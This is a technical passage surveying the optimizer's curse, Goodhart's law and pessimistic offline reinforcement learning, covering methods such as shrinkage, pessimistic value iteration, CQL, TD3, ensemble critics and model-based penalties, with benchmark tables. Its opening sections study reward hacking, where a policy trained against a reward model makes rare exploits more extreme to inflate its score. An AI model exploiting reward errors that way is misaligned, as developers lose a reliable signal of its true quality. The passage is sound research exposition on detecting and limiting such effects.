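The heavy-tailed result proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve V. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hit a target. Once the average reward is large, a policy at the divergence cap may gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by maintaining the quality of its other responses. A bounded reward would prevent this catastrophe, but bounding can introduce other errors. For instance, a stock-trading agent with bounded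 rewards would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond those bounds.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, for heavy-tailed rewards. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic test, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal. They then used an optimization method to search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores. Light-tailed rewards also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, though Kwa and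 colleagues consider exceptions unlikely.

### Errors that depend on the true value

If errors are light-tailed and independent of V, stronger optimization should keep improving V. But Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually made responses worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors were not independent of V, since the features that inflate the reward may also make a response worse.

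The paper gives an example in which selecting for higher scores eventually stops raising V, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. V follows a standard normal distribution. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, because excellent options have no errors to raise their scores. The paper states that the average V of the top scorers goes to 0 as the score cutoff rises. The limit should be 1, since options near the upper end of the noisy range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The average still levels off, whereas it would rise without limit if the errors were independent of V.

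El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V but have thicker tails at lower V. As selection becomes stricter, the average V of the selected options falls without limit. The shrinkage formula uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so an analyst could have both exactly right for every option and still select the worst ones.

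Other kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that if V and the error are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, the average V keeps rising with the score whatever their correlation. In another case they studied, V is exponential, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to accompany low values of V. The average V then falls to zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the power law has a lighter tail, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm optimization does.

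El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms. Their measure of user satisfaction underestimated how much past recommendations would change a user's tastes, but it correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any algorithm was 56,539.

### Is asking for a prior a "wrong-way reduction"?

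David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions*, on the website Meaningness, describes the mistake of replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. An example is trying to predict who will win a game by first predicting each team's exact score, which is harder.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, questions the priors used in Bayesian corrections for the optimizer's curse. The author accepts that these corrections may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and measured outcomes. But most charitable programs have no such record, and people who invent a prior may just be expressing their ignorance in precise terms. For example, when trying to estimate the chance of whole-brain emulation within a lifetime, the author thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles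 on 1 in 1,000.

GiveWell (2011) itself described Bayesian adjustments as very difficult to make both formally and reasonably. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky preferred to state an intuitive prior openly and let others challenge it. The former analyst objects that anyone who can describe a prior can also do the formal calculation, and that if the intuition is too vague to describe as a prior, adjusting for it is ordinary critical thinking and not a Bayesian method.

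A commenter in the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* replied that a Bayesian always has a prior. Someone unsure which of several priors to use can average them, and disagreement about the inputs doesn't refute the mathematical proof that the correction works. The commenter also questioned the proposed alternative of favoring options that look good under several models. Choosing the option that looks good under the most models is still choosing a maximum, so luck will inflate that count.

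Another participant answered that the proof holds for any prior, including one that has nothing to do with reality, and illustrated this with coins. Suppose someone wants the coin most likely to land heads. One coin is known to land heads 90% of the time. The other 9,999 are fair, but the chooser considers every bias equally likely for each of them. The chooser flips each coin ten times. About ten of the fair coins will land heads every time, and the chooser's posterior mean for each of those is 11/12, or 92%. The chooser therefore almost always picks a fair coin, and is less likely to get the good coin than someone who picks at random, whose chance is 1 in 10,000.

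The chooser could detect the bad prior from the flips themselves, although the first commenter objected that the example relies on information the chooser lacks. If every bias were equally common, ten heads in ten flips would come up as often as five, whereas with fair coins five heads is about 250 times as common. An analyst who estimated the prior from all 10,000 coins would see that most results cluster around five heads and would shrink the lucky coins' estimates almost to 50%.

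The charge of a wrong-way reduction is therefore weak when there are many comparable options with known noise, as in A/B testing. It is much stronger for one-off choices between unlike causes, where there are no comparable cases to test the prior against. The Bayesian's best reply is that other methods also rest on untested judgments, which is true but doesn't make the corrected estimate reliable. In a later discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a commenter still preferred ranking programs by several rough lines of reasoning to using one model with a Bayesian correction, arguing that successful forecasters tend to work that way.

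### Which Goodhart effects shrinkage can reach

Scott Garrabrant divided the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four types. Causal Goodhart involves interventions that break the link between proxy and goal, and adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with different aims. The other two types, regressional and extremal, can arise from selection alone. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes regressional Goodhart as the result of selecting on a proxy that equals the goal plus noise, which is the situation behind the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

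Shrinkage is a remedy for regressional Goodhart, which includes the case of independent heavy-tailed errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a related post, assumed independence in order to study the regressional effect, as its authors explain in a comment. This effect can wipe out everything gained by selection, but an analyst with the right noise model can still correct for it, as in the earlier example where an option scoring 5 was better than one scoring 8.

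Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In the first, a simple model fits the ordinary range well but leaves out something that matters at the extremes, like a straight line fitted to the start of a curve. In the second, the relationship changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit but read too low in stronger winds.

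Suppose a reward model has seen only short answers and has learned that longer ones are better, which is true only up to 500 words. The model will overrate every 5,000-word answer in the same way, and the developer can't detect this from its random error on short answers. If the developer shrinks all scores by the fraction that suits short answers, the order stays the same and the longest answer still ranks first. Shrinkage can prevent this only if the developer gives unfamiliar answers a lower prior or a larger uncertainty, which requires a way to identify them.

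## Choosing by a lower bound in offline reinforcement learning

Pessimism deducts a margin for possible error from each estimate and ranks the options by what is left. An option that the chooser knows little about gets a large deduction, so it wins only if its estimate is very high. Unlike shrinkage, pessimism doesn't need a prior for the value of each option. It is central to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, where a system can't test the actions it overrates.

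### One well-tested option and ten lucky ones

The simplest case is a bandit problem, a single choice among several options, called arms, with uncertain rewards. Suppose there are eleven arms. One has a true value of 0.5, and the dataset contains 100 observations of it. The other ten have a true value of 0, with one observation each. Every observation equals the arm's true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average has a standard error of 0.1 for the good arm and 1 for each bad arm.

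The highest of the ten single observations averages 1.54, while the good arm's estimate is close to 0.5. Picking the arm with the highest estimate therefore means picking a bad arm about 97% of the time, and the estimate exceeds the chosen arm's value by 1.53 on average.

Now suppose the chooser first subtracts two standard errors from every estimate. The good arm loses 0.2 and each bad arm loses 2, so a bad arm needs an observation of about 2.3 to win. At least one of the ten gets there about 10% of the time. With a deduction of three standard errors, a bad arm needs about 3.2 and wins less than 1% of the time. But these figures are for only ten bad arms:

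| Deduction, in standard errors | Bad arm wins, 10 bad arms | Bad arm wins, 100 bad arms | Bad arm wins, 1,000 bad arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The usual 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, is right for one arm chosen in advance. Someone choosing among many arms needs a deduction that covers all of them at once. With n arms and normal noise, a deduction of √(2·ln(2n/ξ)) standard errors is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimate is within its own deduction of the true value. For ξ = 5%, the deduction is 3.5 standard errors for 11 arms, 4.6 for a thousand and 5.9 for a million. It grows with the number of arms about as slowly as the optimizer's curse does.

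The lower bound is a poor forecast of what the chosen arm is worth. With ten bad arms and a deduction of three standard errors, the winner's lower bound averages 0.2, although the winner is nearly always the arm worth 0.5. Anyone who needs a forecast can choose by the lower bound and then report the ordinary estimate, which in this example is too high by less than 0.03 on average.

### Pessimistic value iteration

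Most reinforcement learning problems involve a sequence of decisions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the lower-bound rule to these problems with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. The task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the dataset records the states, actions and rewards from earlier runs.

The algorithm starts at the last step and works backward, because the value of an action depends on what the system can earn afterward. At each step h, it does the following:

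1. For every state and action, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, using the values already computed for step h + 1. After the last step, this value is zero.
2. Subtract an uncertainty term, Γ, which is larger for states and actions that the data cover poorly.
3. Raise any negative result to zero, and lower any result above H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps could pay.
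4. In each state, choose the action with the highest resulting score.
5. Record that score as the state's value, for use at step h − 1.

If the states and actions fit in a finite table, Γ can be β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state at that step. The multiplier β grows with the size of the problem and the required confidence. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of features and estimate values by linear regression. The regression estimate is a posterior mean under a prior centered on zero, and Γ is β times the posterior standard deviation. This version therefore shrinks each estimate before subtracting Γ.

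Suppose that in a two-step task the first action leads to room A or room B, and only the second action earns a reward. In room A, the data contain one trial of a risky action, with a reward of 0.9, and many trials of a safe action, with an average reward of 0.4. Room B has one well-tested action, with an average reward of 0.5. Without a deduction, one lucky trial gives room A an estimated value of 0.9, so the system goes there to take the risky action. Now let Γ be 1 for the risky action and 0.1 for the other two second-step actions. The risky action scores −0.1, which the algorithm raises to 0, and the safe action scores 0.3, so room A's value is 0.3. Room B's value is 0.4, so the system goes to B if the two first-step actions have equal deductions.

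Luck can mislead a system even when the rewards themselves are certain. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a society where good deeds make a good final state more likely and only people who reach one are rewarded. In a small sample, some people behave badly and still reach a good state. A system that ignores its uncertainty could learn from them that bad behavior leads to rewards.

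### Three sources of loss

The loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. Jin and colleagues split it into three parts. For a single decision, with U as the score that the chooser maximizes, the split is

V(best) − V(chosen) = [U(chosen) − V(chosen)] + [V(best) − U(best)] + [U(best) − U(chosen)].

- **Spurious correlation** is U(chosen) − V(chosen), the overstatement.
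- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is V(best) − U(best), the amount by which the score underrates the best option.
- **Optimization error** is U(best) − U(chosen), which is zero or negative if the chooser picks the highest score.

The term is called "spurious correlation" because the choice and the errors come from the same data. In a one-step problem, this is the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues note that a single arm with one observation can make the term large.

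A large overstatement doesn't always mean a large loss. In the eleven-arm example, picking the highest raw estimate gives an average spurious correlation of 1.53, intrinsic uncertainty of 0 and optimization error of −1.04, which add up to an average loss of 0.49. If all the arms are equally good, optimization error cancels the other two terms and the loss is zero.

In a problem with several steps, the errors add up along a path. Spurious correlation is the sum of the overestimates along the learned policy's path, and intrinsic uncertainty is the sum of the underestimates along the best policy's path.

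### The guarantee and its proof

Jin and colleagues call Γ a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimate in the algorithm's first operation is within Γ of its correct value for every state, action and step at once. Their theorem states that when these bounds hold,

loss ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path).

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, give a short proof for a single decision. Let L be an option's estimate minus its Γ. Then

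V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ V(best) − L(chosen) ≤ V(best) − L(best) ≤ 2Γ(best).

The first inequality holds because the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because that lower bound is the highest of any option. The last holds because the best option's estimate may be too low by up to Γ, and the deduction lowers it by another Γ.

Pessimism removes spurious correlation as a source of loss because no option's score exceeds its true value. The number of bad options and the quality of the data on them now affect the bound only through the size of Γ.

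Intrinsic uncertainty remains because the data may contain too little information about the best policy. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. In their example, the first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a state that gives no reward. Two actions have unknown chances of reaching the good state, and every other action has the same chance as the worse of the two. If the data contain few trials of those two actions, no method can reliably tell which is better. The resulting lower bound on the loss matches the theorem's bound for linear problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

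The guarantee can be very loose. In the eleven-arm example, a deduction of 3.5 standard errors gives Γ = 0.35 for the good arm, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.70. But no choice can lose more than 0.5, and the rule's average loss is below 0.001. With 400 observations of the good arm instead of 100, the theorem's limit falls to 0.35.

### Which data the method needs

Because the bound depends only on Γ along the best policy's path, the dataset doesn't have to cover every action and can even come from a mediocre policy. If a poor driver sometimes makes the right move in each situation, records of their driving may be enough to learn to drive better than they do. Jiang and Xie point out that the same proof works with any other policy in place of the best one. So even if the data don't cover the best policy, the learned policy will do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

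Choosing the arm with the most observations sometimes works better than choosing by lower bound. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied bandits in which the best arm accounts for a share 1/C of N observations. Ignoring logarithms, the lower-bound rule's loss shrinks in proportion to √(C/N). If the best arm has more than half the data, the loss from choosing the most-observed arm shrinks exponentially as N grows. In the eleven-arm example, this rule picks the good arm every time. But it works only if whoever collected the data already favored the best arm, and the lower-bound rule can't match it unless its user knows that in advance.

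The advantage disappears when the best arm depends on the situation. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, for problems with at least two situations and one decision in each, the lower-bound rule has the best possible rate for every value of C, up to logarithmic factors.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, methods that plan with an estimated model of the environment can reach the statistical optimum even when data are extremely scarce. Standard versions of Q-learning, which estimate action values directly, fall short of that optimum in some cases. Many of the statistical limits beyond such basic settings are still unknown.

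### Bounds that must hold everywhere

As with shrinkage, underestimating the noise in a single arm can undo the protection. Suppose one of the ten bad arms has a noise standard deviation of 5, but the chooser assumes it is 1. With a deduction of three standard errors, the chooser picks that arm about 26% of the time, compared with 0.7% for all ten bad arms combined when the noise estimates are right.

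Valid bounds are harder to find when there are several steps. The algorithm estimates the value of an action from next-state values computed from the same data, so the errors at different steps are related. In the linear case, Jin and colleagues handle this by making Γ large enough to cover every value function the next step could have produced. The multiplier β then grows in proportion to the number of features, d.

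They also give a version that uses a separate part of the dataset for each step. This removes the dependence and makes β grow with √d instead of d, but leaves each step with only 1/H of the data. Splitting the data is worthwhile when the task has fewer steps than features.

Neural networks have no comparable formula for Γ, and the algorithms developers use either approximate it or avoid it. Deng and colleagues attribute earlier failures of uncertainty-based pessimism to poor uncertainty estimates.

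### Lower bounds on whole policies

Later methods do not need a separate bound on every action. Jiang and Xie describe one that starts with a set of candidate Q-functions, such as all those a given model can represent. Under a policy's true Q-function, the value of an action must equal its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For each policy, the method discards the candidates that violate this equation on the data by more than chance would explain. It then rates the policy by the lowest value that any remaining candidate gives it, and selects the policy with the highest rating.

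If the candidates include the policy's true Q-function, that function very probably survives, so the rating is a valid lower bound. The loss relative to any comparison policy is at most proportional to

√(C · ln(|F|·|Π|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of records, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state and action and how often the data do. The logarithm is the price of a wider search, as it was in the formula for many arms.

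This approach works for more problems than pessimistic value iteration. To keep its regressions accurate, the older algorithm typically needs a model that can represent the result of the first operation for any next-state values. A linear model can do this only if the environment itself is linear in the chosen features. The newer method needs the candidates to include every policy's true Q-function, but it has a stronger requirement of this kind only for the comparison policy. In linear problems, it also needs less data coverage, because the records need only cover the comparison policy's average features, not every combination that the policy encounters.

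Searching all policies and all candidate Q-functions is usually impossible in practice. An algorithm called PSPI instead repeatedly finds the most pessimistic plausible Q-function for the current policy, then raises the probability of actions to which that function assigns high values. It outputs a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. PSPI is efficient for linear models, but with neural networks the most pessimistic function is hard to find. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions replace this search with standard updates and lose the guarantee. Pessimistic value iteration also loses its guarantee if developers use a neural network and calculate Γ from its last-layer features.

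Another variant uses a lower bound on a policy's improvement over a reference policy, such as the one a company already uses. The bound is the policy's smallest improvement under any model of the environment that fits the data, and the method chooses the policy with the highest bound. The reference policy's own bound is zero, so the chosen policy's bound is at least zero, and the chosen policy is no worse than the reference as long as the true environment is among those models.

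### Data from the real environment, with the real reward

All these guarantees concern errors caused by limited data. Jin and colleagues assume that the dataset is "compliant", meaning that each recorded reward and next state follows the real environment's rules, given the recorded state and action. The actions can come from any source, even an adversary.

Compliance fails when the records leave out something that affected both the action and the result. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look strong, but don't record how strong they look. The drug will seem better than it is. More records of the same kind will make Γ smaller without reducing this error. Jiang and Xie describe this problem, confounding, as a significant challenge that requires techniques from causal inference.

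A wrong reward has the same effect. Suppose a twelfth arm is worth 0 but its recorded rewards are always 1 too high, and the dataset contains 100 observations of it. After a deduction of three standard errors, it scores 0.7 on average, compared with 0.2 for the arm worth 0.5, so the twelfth arm wins almost every time. With 10,000 observations, its score rises to 0.97. The lower bound is valid for the recorded reward, and the theorem correctly limits how much of that reward the chooser loses. The theorem does not limit the loss of true value, because Γ measures only how far the estimate may be from the average recorded reward.

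## How pessimistic reinforcement learning algorithms are built, and what they score

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts an uncertainty term that has no formula for neural networks, so practical algorithms use substitutes. Some take the lowest estimate from several Q-functions, some lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and some penalize uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. Using the lowest estimate began in ordinary reinforcement learning, where systems overestimate the values of actions even though they can test them.

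### How overestimation compounds

Q-learning, a standard way to learn a Q-function, moves each estimate toward a target built from other estimates:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward the system just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum favors actions whose values are overestimated, and the target carries those errors into the previous state's estimate, where another maximum adds to them.

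Suppose every action has a true value of 0, and each state offers ten actions that all lead to the same next state. Each round of training recalculates the Q-values from the current targets and adds new normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. After the first round, the Q-values average 0. In the second round, every target includes the largest of ten errors, which averages 1.54, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the average Q-value rises to about 1.5. It reaches 3.0 after the third round and levels off at about 152, roughly a hundred times the overestimate from a single choice.

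Estimation errors don't have to be random to cause overestimation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m actions of equal value whose errors add up to zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They also found that DQN, a deep Q-learning system that plays Atari video games, overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. Overestimation isn't always harmful, though, since DQN played Pong optimally despite it.

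### Two estimators instead of one

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two Q-functions and randomly assigns each experience to one of them. The target for the first is

target = r + γ · Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)).

In double Q-learning, Q₁ chooses the action and Q₂ evaluates it, and they swap roles when Q₂ is updated. If their errors are independent, an action that Q₁ overestimates by chance gets an unbiased value from Q₂. Splitting a dataset guards against chance errors in the same way. In the example with ten equal actions, this removes the overestimation.

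Double DQN applies the idea without training a second network. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to stabilize training, and Double DQN uses that copy as the evaluator. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested both systems on 49 games, using a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. The median score was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

However, an older copy has many of the same errors as the current network. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates for this reason. When they trained two Q-functions, overestimation fell further and scores improved on 47 of 57 games.

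Robots can't list their possible actions, because a motor can apply any force within a range. Actor-critic methods therefore train a policy network, the actor, to produce actions that a Q-function, the critic, scores highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this gradual search also causes overestimation. An older copy of the critic gave little protection, because actor-critic policies change slowly and the two versions stayed too similar. Two trained critics worked better but still learned from the same data and from each other's estimates. Their algorithm, TD3, uses the lower of the two estimates:

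target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

The actor picks a′ to maximize Q₁, and both critics train on this target. With ten equally good actions and independent errors, the highest Q₁ is 1.54 too high on average, while the minimum of that value and Q₂ is 0.05 too low. If the actor didn't favor actions with high Q₁, the minimum would be 0.56 too low. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several experiments have found such underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues consider it much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions, which keeps their errors out of later targets.

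They tested the parts of TD3 on simulated robots. The figures are average total rewards:

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum | Double Q-learning in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |

Using the minimum raised the score almost fivefold on Ant and by about 80% on Walker2d and Hopper, but made no real difference on HalfCheetah.

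### Conservative Q-Learning

In offline reinforcement learning, taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can still greatly overestimate a policy's return. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured the overestimate by subtracting a learned policy's real return from the return its Q-function predicted. They used datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot, from D4RL, which became the standard benchmark for offline methods. With two critics, the overestimate ranged from 3.7 million to 26 trillion.

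Their own algorithm, CQL, changes how the Q-function learns. It minimizes

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the data's actions) + ½ · (average squared distance from the targets).

The first part lowers the average Q-value of actions that the policy favors and raises the average Q-value of actions in the data, with a strength set by the number α. In the version tested most, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions replaces the first average, so the highest Q-values are lowered the most.

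If the Q-values fit in a table, the solution is

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action and b(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose the policy takes each of two actions half the time, but one makes up 10% of the data and the other 90%. CQL lowers the rare action by 4α and raises the common one by 0.44α. The policy's average Q-value falls by 1.78α.

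Kumar and colleagues prove that under CQL, the policy's average Q-value in each state is very probably no higher than its true value, provided α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The Q-value of a single action can still be too high, as it may be for the common action in the example. A version of CQL that never raises Q-values makes every Q-value a lower bound, but a much looser one. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some idealized neural networks, but not the deep networks used in the experiments. The guarantee also requires the policy to change slowly while it is learning.

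The table shows the overstatement on three Hopper datasets. A medium policy is about a third as good as an expert one.

| Source of the data | CQL | CQL that only lowers | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| A policy during its training | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

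CQL's estimates were too low in every case, as intended. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On a mixture of random and expert data for Hopper, CQL scored 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best earlier method. CQL's gains were small when all the data came from a single policy.

CQL's deduction depends on how much more often the policy takes an action than it appears in the data, not on how uncertain the action's value is. For a given α, the deduction is therefore the same with a hundred records as with a million. If a policy always takes the same action, the deduction is α when that action appears in half the records and 99α when it appears in 1% of them, even if those records clearly show that the action is good. This may explain why, in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL performed worse on mixtures of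 random and expert data as the random share rose.

### The minimum of many Q-functions

An, Moon and colleagues found in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) that taking the minimum of the critics' value estimates works offline if the ensemble is large enough. Their algorithm, SAC-N, extends soft actor-critic, a widely used method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. SAC-N trains N critics, uses their minimum in the targets, and trains the actor to maximize that minimum.

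If the N estimates of an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of them averages

m − c · σ,

where c is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the same number as the overstatement for N equally good options. The minimum therefore acts like a lower bound that subtracts c standard deviations from the mean. Training pulls the critics toward the same targets for actions in the data, so they agree there. They tend to disagree about other actions, which get a larger deduction.

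The multiplier grows slowly, from 1.54 with 10 critics to about 3.04 with 500. Yet SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on some Hopper datasets, which is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that 20 critics failed. Five or fewer were enough on datasets with more varied behavior, such as the full record of a policy's training.

An and colleagues attribute the need for so many critics to the similar ways their estimates can change as an action moves away from the data. Suppose two critics both give a value of 10 to an action in the data. If both estimates rise by 3 for a slightly different action, the minimum is 13, with nothing deducted even if 13 is badly wrong. If one rises by 3 and the other falls by 3, the minimum is 7. An and colleagues prove that when all the critics' slopes are nearly the same, the action can move in at least one direction with the critics barely disagreeing.

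Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes each pair of critics for having similar slopes:

η/(N − 1) · (sum of the pairwise similarities between slopes),

where η sets the strength. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper tasks. Across 18 datasets for three simulated robots, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with two critics | 16.2 |
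| Imitating the data | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

The larger difference was in time and memory. On the Hopper dataset that needed the most critics, SAC-N took 44 seconds per thousand training steps and used 5.1 GB of memory, while EDAC took 31 seconds and used 1.8 GB. EDAC also scored higher than SAC-N, 52.1 to 9.5, on a small dataset of people guiding a robotic hand to align a pen. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the size of the ensemble as SAC-N's weakness.

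EDAC's training loss makes its critics' estimates differ more, so their spread near the data reflects the developer's choice of η as well as any real lack of evidence.

### Separate targets for each Q-function

SAC-N and EDAC give all their critics the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this common practice can raise an estimate that it should lower. They analyzed two methods for very wide networks, both of which subtract one standard deviation from the ensemble's mean. One method subtracts it in the shared targets and again at the end, while the other gives each network its own target and subtracts it only at the end.

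The problem arises because neural networks generalize, so changing one target can push other estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose the networks' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 at point A and 1 at point B, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the estimate at A rises by 0.5 whenever a target based on B falls by 1. Shared pessimism lowers the target by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which raises the estimate at A by 0.45. Subtracting A's own standard deviation of 0.2 still leaves the estimate 0.25 higher than it would be without pessimism.

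With separate targets, the networks' disagreement about B carries over to A. If the disagreements at the two points are independent, the standard deviation at A becomes √(0.2² + 0.45²), or 0.49, and subtracting it lowers the estimate. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this method never turns the deduction into a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of small random problems with shared targets and discarded the unstable ones. In 221 of the remaining simulations, at least one estimate received a bonus instead of a deduction.

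Their algorithm, MSG, uses separate targets and trains the policy to maximize the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Its clearest gains came on D4RL's mazes, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only at the goal. In the data, the robot runs along arbitrary paths, so the algorithm has to piece together a route from parts of different runs. The table compares MSG with CQL and with implicit Q-learning (IQL), the strongest earlier method on these tasks apart from some specialized methods.

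| Maze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on these tasks with both 4 and 64 networks, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On the running tasks, the shared minimum matched MSG with 4 networks, but with 64 its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. SAC-N and EDAC did well on similar tasks with shared targets, so the flaw doesn't always hurt performance.

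With 64 separate networks, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. To reduce the computation, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried ensembles whose members share most of their weights, but these failed on the mazes under most settings.

Even with separate networks, MSG sometimes needed an extra CQL-style term on narrow datasets, such as those containing only expert behavior. An ensemble trained without examples of bad actions has little basis for predicting how bad they would be.

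### Penalties in a learned model of the environment

Model-based algorithms learn to predict the environment itself. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward, use it to generate artificial experience, and train a policy on a mixture of real and artificial data. A policy trained this way can exploit the model's mistakes, so many of these algorithms subtract a penalty from the targets. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, summarize two influential penalties:

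- MOPO: the variance of the predicted next state s′.
- MOBILE: the variance of r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) over several sampled next states, where π(s′) is the policy's action there.

Suppose the model is uncertain whether an action will leave a robot to the left or right of a table. MOPO penalizes the action even if the two positions are equally good. MOBILE penalizes it only if their estimated values differ, which avoids unnecessary penalties but relies on the Q-function. If the Q-function overestimates two equally good positions by the same amount, MOBILE applies no penalty.

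MOBILE draws ten samples to estimate each penalty. A variance estimated from ten normal draws is typically off by almost half, and Akgül and colleagues argue that this noise slows training and forces developers to use larger penalties. Their algorithm, MOMBO, instead approximates how uncertainty about the next state passes through each layer of the Q-network. It learned faster than the sampling methods and reached similar final scores.

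The theory gives little assurance about the size of the penalties. With a maximum reward of 11.7 per step, as in one running task, and a discount factor γ of 0.99, no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 1,170. Akgül and colleagues derive an upper limit on the loss from sampled penalties. For ten samples and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is about 6,200 even before it is multiplied by the number of steps and a factor for the size of the network's weights.

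### D4RL scores up to 2026

By 2021, D4RL's running tasks left little room for improvement. EDAC scored above 100 on half of the 18 datasets, and its low scores were mainly on data from random policies, where it got between 17 and 28.

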